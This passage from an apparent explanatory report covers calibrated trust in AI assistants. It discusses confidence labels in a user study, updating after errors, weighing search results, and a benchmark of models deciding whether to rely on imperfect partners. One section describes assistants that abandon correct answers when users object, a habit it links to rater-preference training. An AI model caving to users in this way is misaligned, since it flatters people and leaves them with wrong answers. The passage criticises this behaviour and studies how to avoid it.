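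Some researchers think models contain a better signal of truth that nobody has found how to extract. If they are right, models could withhold wrong answers while losing fewer right ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact, but say it is worth looking for. Their own argument is strongest for questions where a user can easily check a doubtful answer.

### Do confidence labels help users?

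An expression of doubt helps only if the user responds to it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence and sources to 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw a picture of one conversation, about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or caring for a snake plant, in which the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. Below the answer was a high- or low-confidence label, a speech bubble with the same message, a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons for the sources, which in one version came with a sentence of confidence or doubt in the answer itself. A control group saw only the answer.

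Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people could barely tell them apart. Among those who saw a confidence signal, high confidence raised the rating by about as much as being right did (3.77 versus 3.62 for low confidence). The researchers had attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the signal didn't indicate accuracy, but participants didn't know that. The small difference between ratings for high and low confidence suggests many people would also give little weight to a reliable signal.

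Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Their trust, also rated from 1 to 5, rose by about 0.45 points if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, and the kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Trust fell more on average after high confidence than after low (0.57 versus 0.41 points, with right and wrong answers combined). Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable, because a confident error does more damage. But excessive caution does harm too, since low confidence in correct answers cost participants in the betting experiment described earlier almost as much money as confident errors did.

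The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether the indicators changed what people would do or made them reject correct answers. In an earlier study cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones.

The indicators may also have been hard to interpret. In interviews with eight users, some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the assistant had already checked the answer. Someone who reads "85%" that way will check less than they should. "About 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong" would be harder to misread, if the developer has the data to support it.

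### After an error

Suppose the manager asks an assistant for a van's oil capacity, tyre pressure and service interval, then finds that the oil capacity is wrong. The assistant should give the correct figure and its source, then check its earlier answers for the same fault. If it took the oil capacity from the manual for an older model, the tyre pressure and service interval may be wrong too, and the manager may already have used them.

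When an assistant finds an error in one answer, it should lower its confidence in other answers that relied on the same source, sometimes by a lot. Suppose it gives several figures from a van's manual, and there is a 4% chance that it has the wrong manual, which would make every figure wrong. If it has the right manual, each figure has a 99% chance of being right. Each figure is therefore about 95% likely to be right initially. Finding one wrong figure raises the chance of a wrong manual to 81% and leaves each of the others only about 19% likely to be right. The error is almost no evidence about the assistant's answer to a question about French history. A general warning that it sometimes makes mistakes would therefore be too weak for the van figures and unnecessary for the history answer.

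Last, it should suggest a check that doesn't depend on its own word, such as reading the tyre-pressure label on the van, because its account of the error may also be wrong. Yona and colleagues cite research in which training models to confess to deliberate safety violations didn't carry over to hallucinations. They infer that a model can't report an error it can't detect. An assistant that doesn't know why it was wrong should say so and treat all its figures for the van as doubtful.

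An assistant's apology is almost no evidence that it made a mistake if it apologizes nearly every time someone objects. Suppose it apologizes 95% of the time when it was wrong and 90% of the time when it was right. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a user who thought the answer had a 50% chance of being wrong should raise that estimate to only 51% after the apology. If it apologized 90% of the time when wrong and 10% when right, the ratio would be 9, and the user should raise the estimate to 90%. A polite apology does no harm, but users shouldn't treat it as a correction.

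### When the user is wrong

An assistant that backs down too easily can also change right answers to wrong ones. Training may encourage this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that developers train models on human ratings and that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and users object to five of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. If it always changes its answer when users object, it corrects five errors and creates nine, so it ends up with 86 right answers. If it never changes its answer, it stays at 90. If it checks again after each objection and gets the answer right 80% of the time, it ends up with about 92.

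These users object to half of the wrong answers and only a tenth of the right ones, so an objection should lower the assistant's confidence from 90% to 64%. That is a good reason to check again and admit some doubt, but not to adopt the user's answer. The assistant should lower its confidence more if the user gives a reason it can examine, such as a page number in the manual, than if she just repeats that it is wrong. If the question is how many e's are in "seventeen", the assistant can settle it by counting the letters.

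### Can assistants judge unreliable partners?

An assistant has to weigh objections from users along with information from web pages, other programs and other models. Like the manager, it has to choose whether to rely on each source, check it or do without it.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on this choice in 324 simulated jobs with imperfect partners. Each job had three decisions, such as whether to delegate work, test a partner, help it improve or take over. The instructions stated how often each kind of partner succeeds and what every action and failure costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost over the rest of the job. They counted only that action as correct.

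In one job, a partner does a task of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise, it succeeds 30% of the time. After the first task, a software change may alter the partner's skill at X. A failure on the last task costs 12, and a backup that never fails costs 3.5.

If the first task succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to 87.5%, then falls to 72.5% because of the software change. The partner then has a 73.5% chance of completing the last task, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18 and is better than using the backup. If the first task fails, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, and using the backup is better. The result of the Y task should make no difference, because skill at Y is unrelated to skill at X.

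The table shows how often each model got all three decisions right, how often it bought a test it should have skipped, and how often it paid slightly more at first to learn something worth more later.

| Model | All three decisions right | Needless tests (of 32) | Paid to learn when worthwhile (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 5 | 9 |
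| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56% | 14 | 3 |

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no value because no result could have improved a later decision. Most models were better at noticing evidence than at choosing the right response to it. In one job, the best choice was a basic contract if the partner had succeeded and a more expensive performance contract if it had failed. Gemini and Sonnet correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they chose too much both times, taking the performance contract after a success and a still more protective one after a failure.

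Some models also missed what they could learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning job, reserving two advisers' routes initially cost slightly less than relying on one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860). But reserving both showed only whether at least one route had worked, so the model learned less about either adviser, and the expected total cost was higher (9.28 versus 8.68). Sonnet and Haiku both reserved the two routes. Yet Sonnet bought a separate audit in all seven jobs where one offered a similar lesson.

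For 24 of the jobs, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probability that each partner was in each state. This corrected some decisions but made others wrong. GPT-6 Luna, for example, corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Accurate information about a partner's reliability is therefore not enough if the model can't work out how to act on it.

Sol's result shows that a model can make these decisions almost perfectly when someone supplies the probabilities and costs. Web pages don't come with either, so the test leaves out the hardest part of judging a real source. Each model also did each job only once, and DeepSeek and Qwen failed some jobs because they gave a reply that the scoring program couldn't read, which ended the job.

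### Search results, tools and other models

An assistant should search when the result could change its answer and the likely improvement is large enough to justify the search. Yona and colleagues point out that it can't judge this without an estimate of its confidence in its current answer, and they cite studies in which models searched far more than necessary. Tests that score only the final answer don't detect this problem, because a model can get full marks by looking up facts it could have given without searching.

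An unnecessary search is usually a smaller fault than misplaced trust, since a search may take seconds and a wrong answer can waste hours of the user's time. But the company running the assistant pays for the search, while the user bears most of the harm from an error. A company that considers only its own costs will make its assistant search too little on questions where errors do users the most harm.

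After searching, the assistant has to weigh what it found against what it already believed. Suppose it is 90% sure of one of two possible dates, and it finds a page that gives the other. If such pages are right 80% of the time, its confidence should fall to 69%. A second page that reached the same date independently should lower it to 36%, so the assistant should switch. If the second page copied the first, the assistant should stay at 69%, keep its answer and tell the user about the conflict. An assistant that only counts pages would switch in both cases, and anyone could mislead it by publishing the same false claim twice.

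Agreement between models needs the same care, because models that learned from the same text can share its mistakes. Asking one model twice, as in the test by Kalai and colleagues, reveals inconsistent answers but not a mistake the model makes every time. A calculator or a primary document is often a better check than another model.

The assistant should also keep separate records for its tools, as the manager does for brakes and electrical faults. If a search tool returns an outdated price, the assistant should doubt the tool's other prices but has little reason to doubt the calculator. People discover many errors only after a conversation has ended, so the company that runs the assistant has to collect them. The assistant can help by telling the user which page or tool each important claim came from. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the user can then tell whether to doubt the page, the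 tool or the assistant's reading of what it found.
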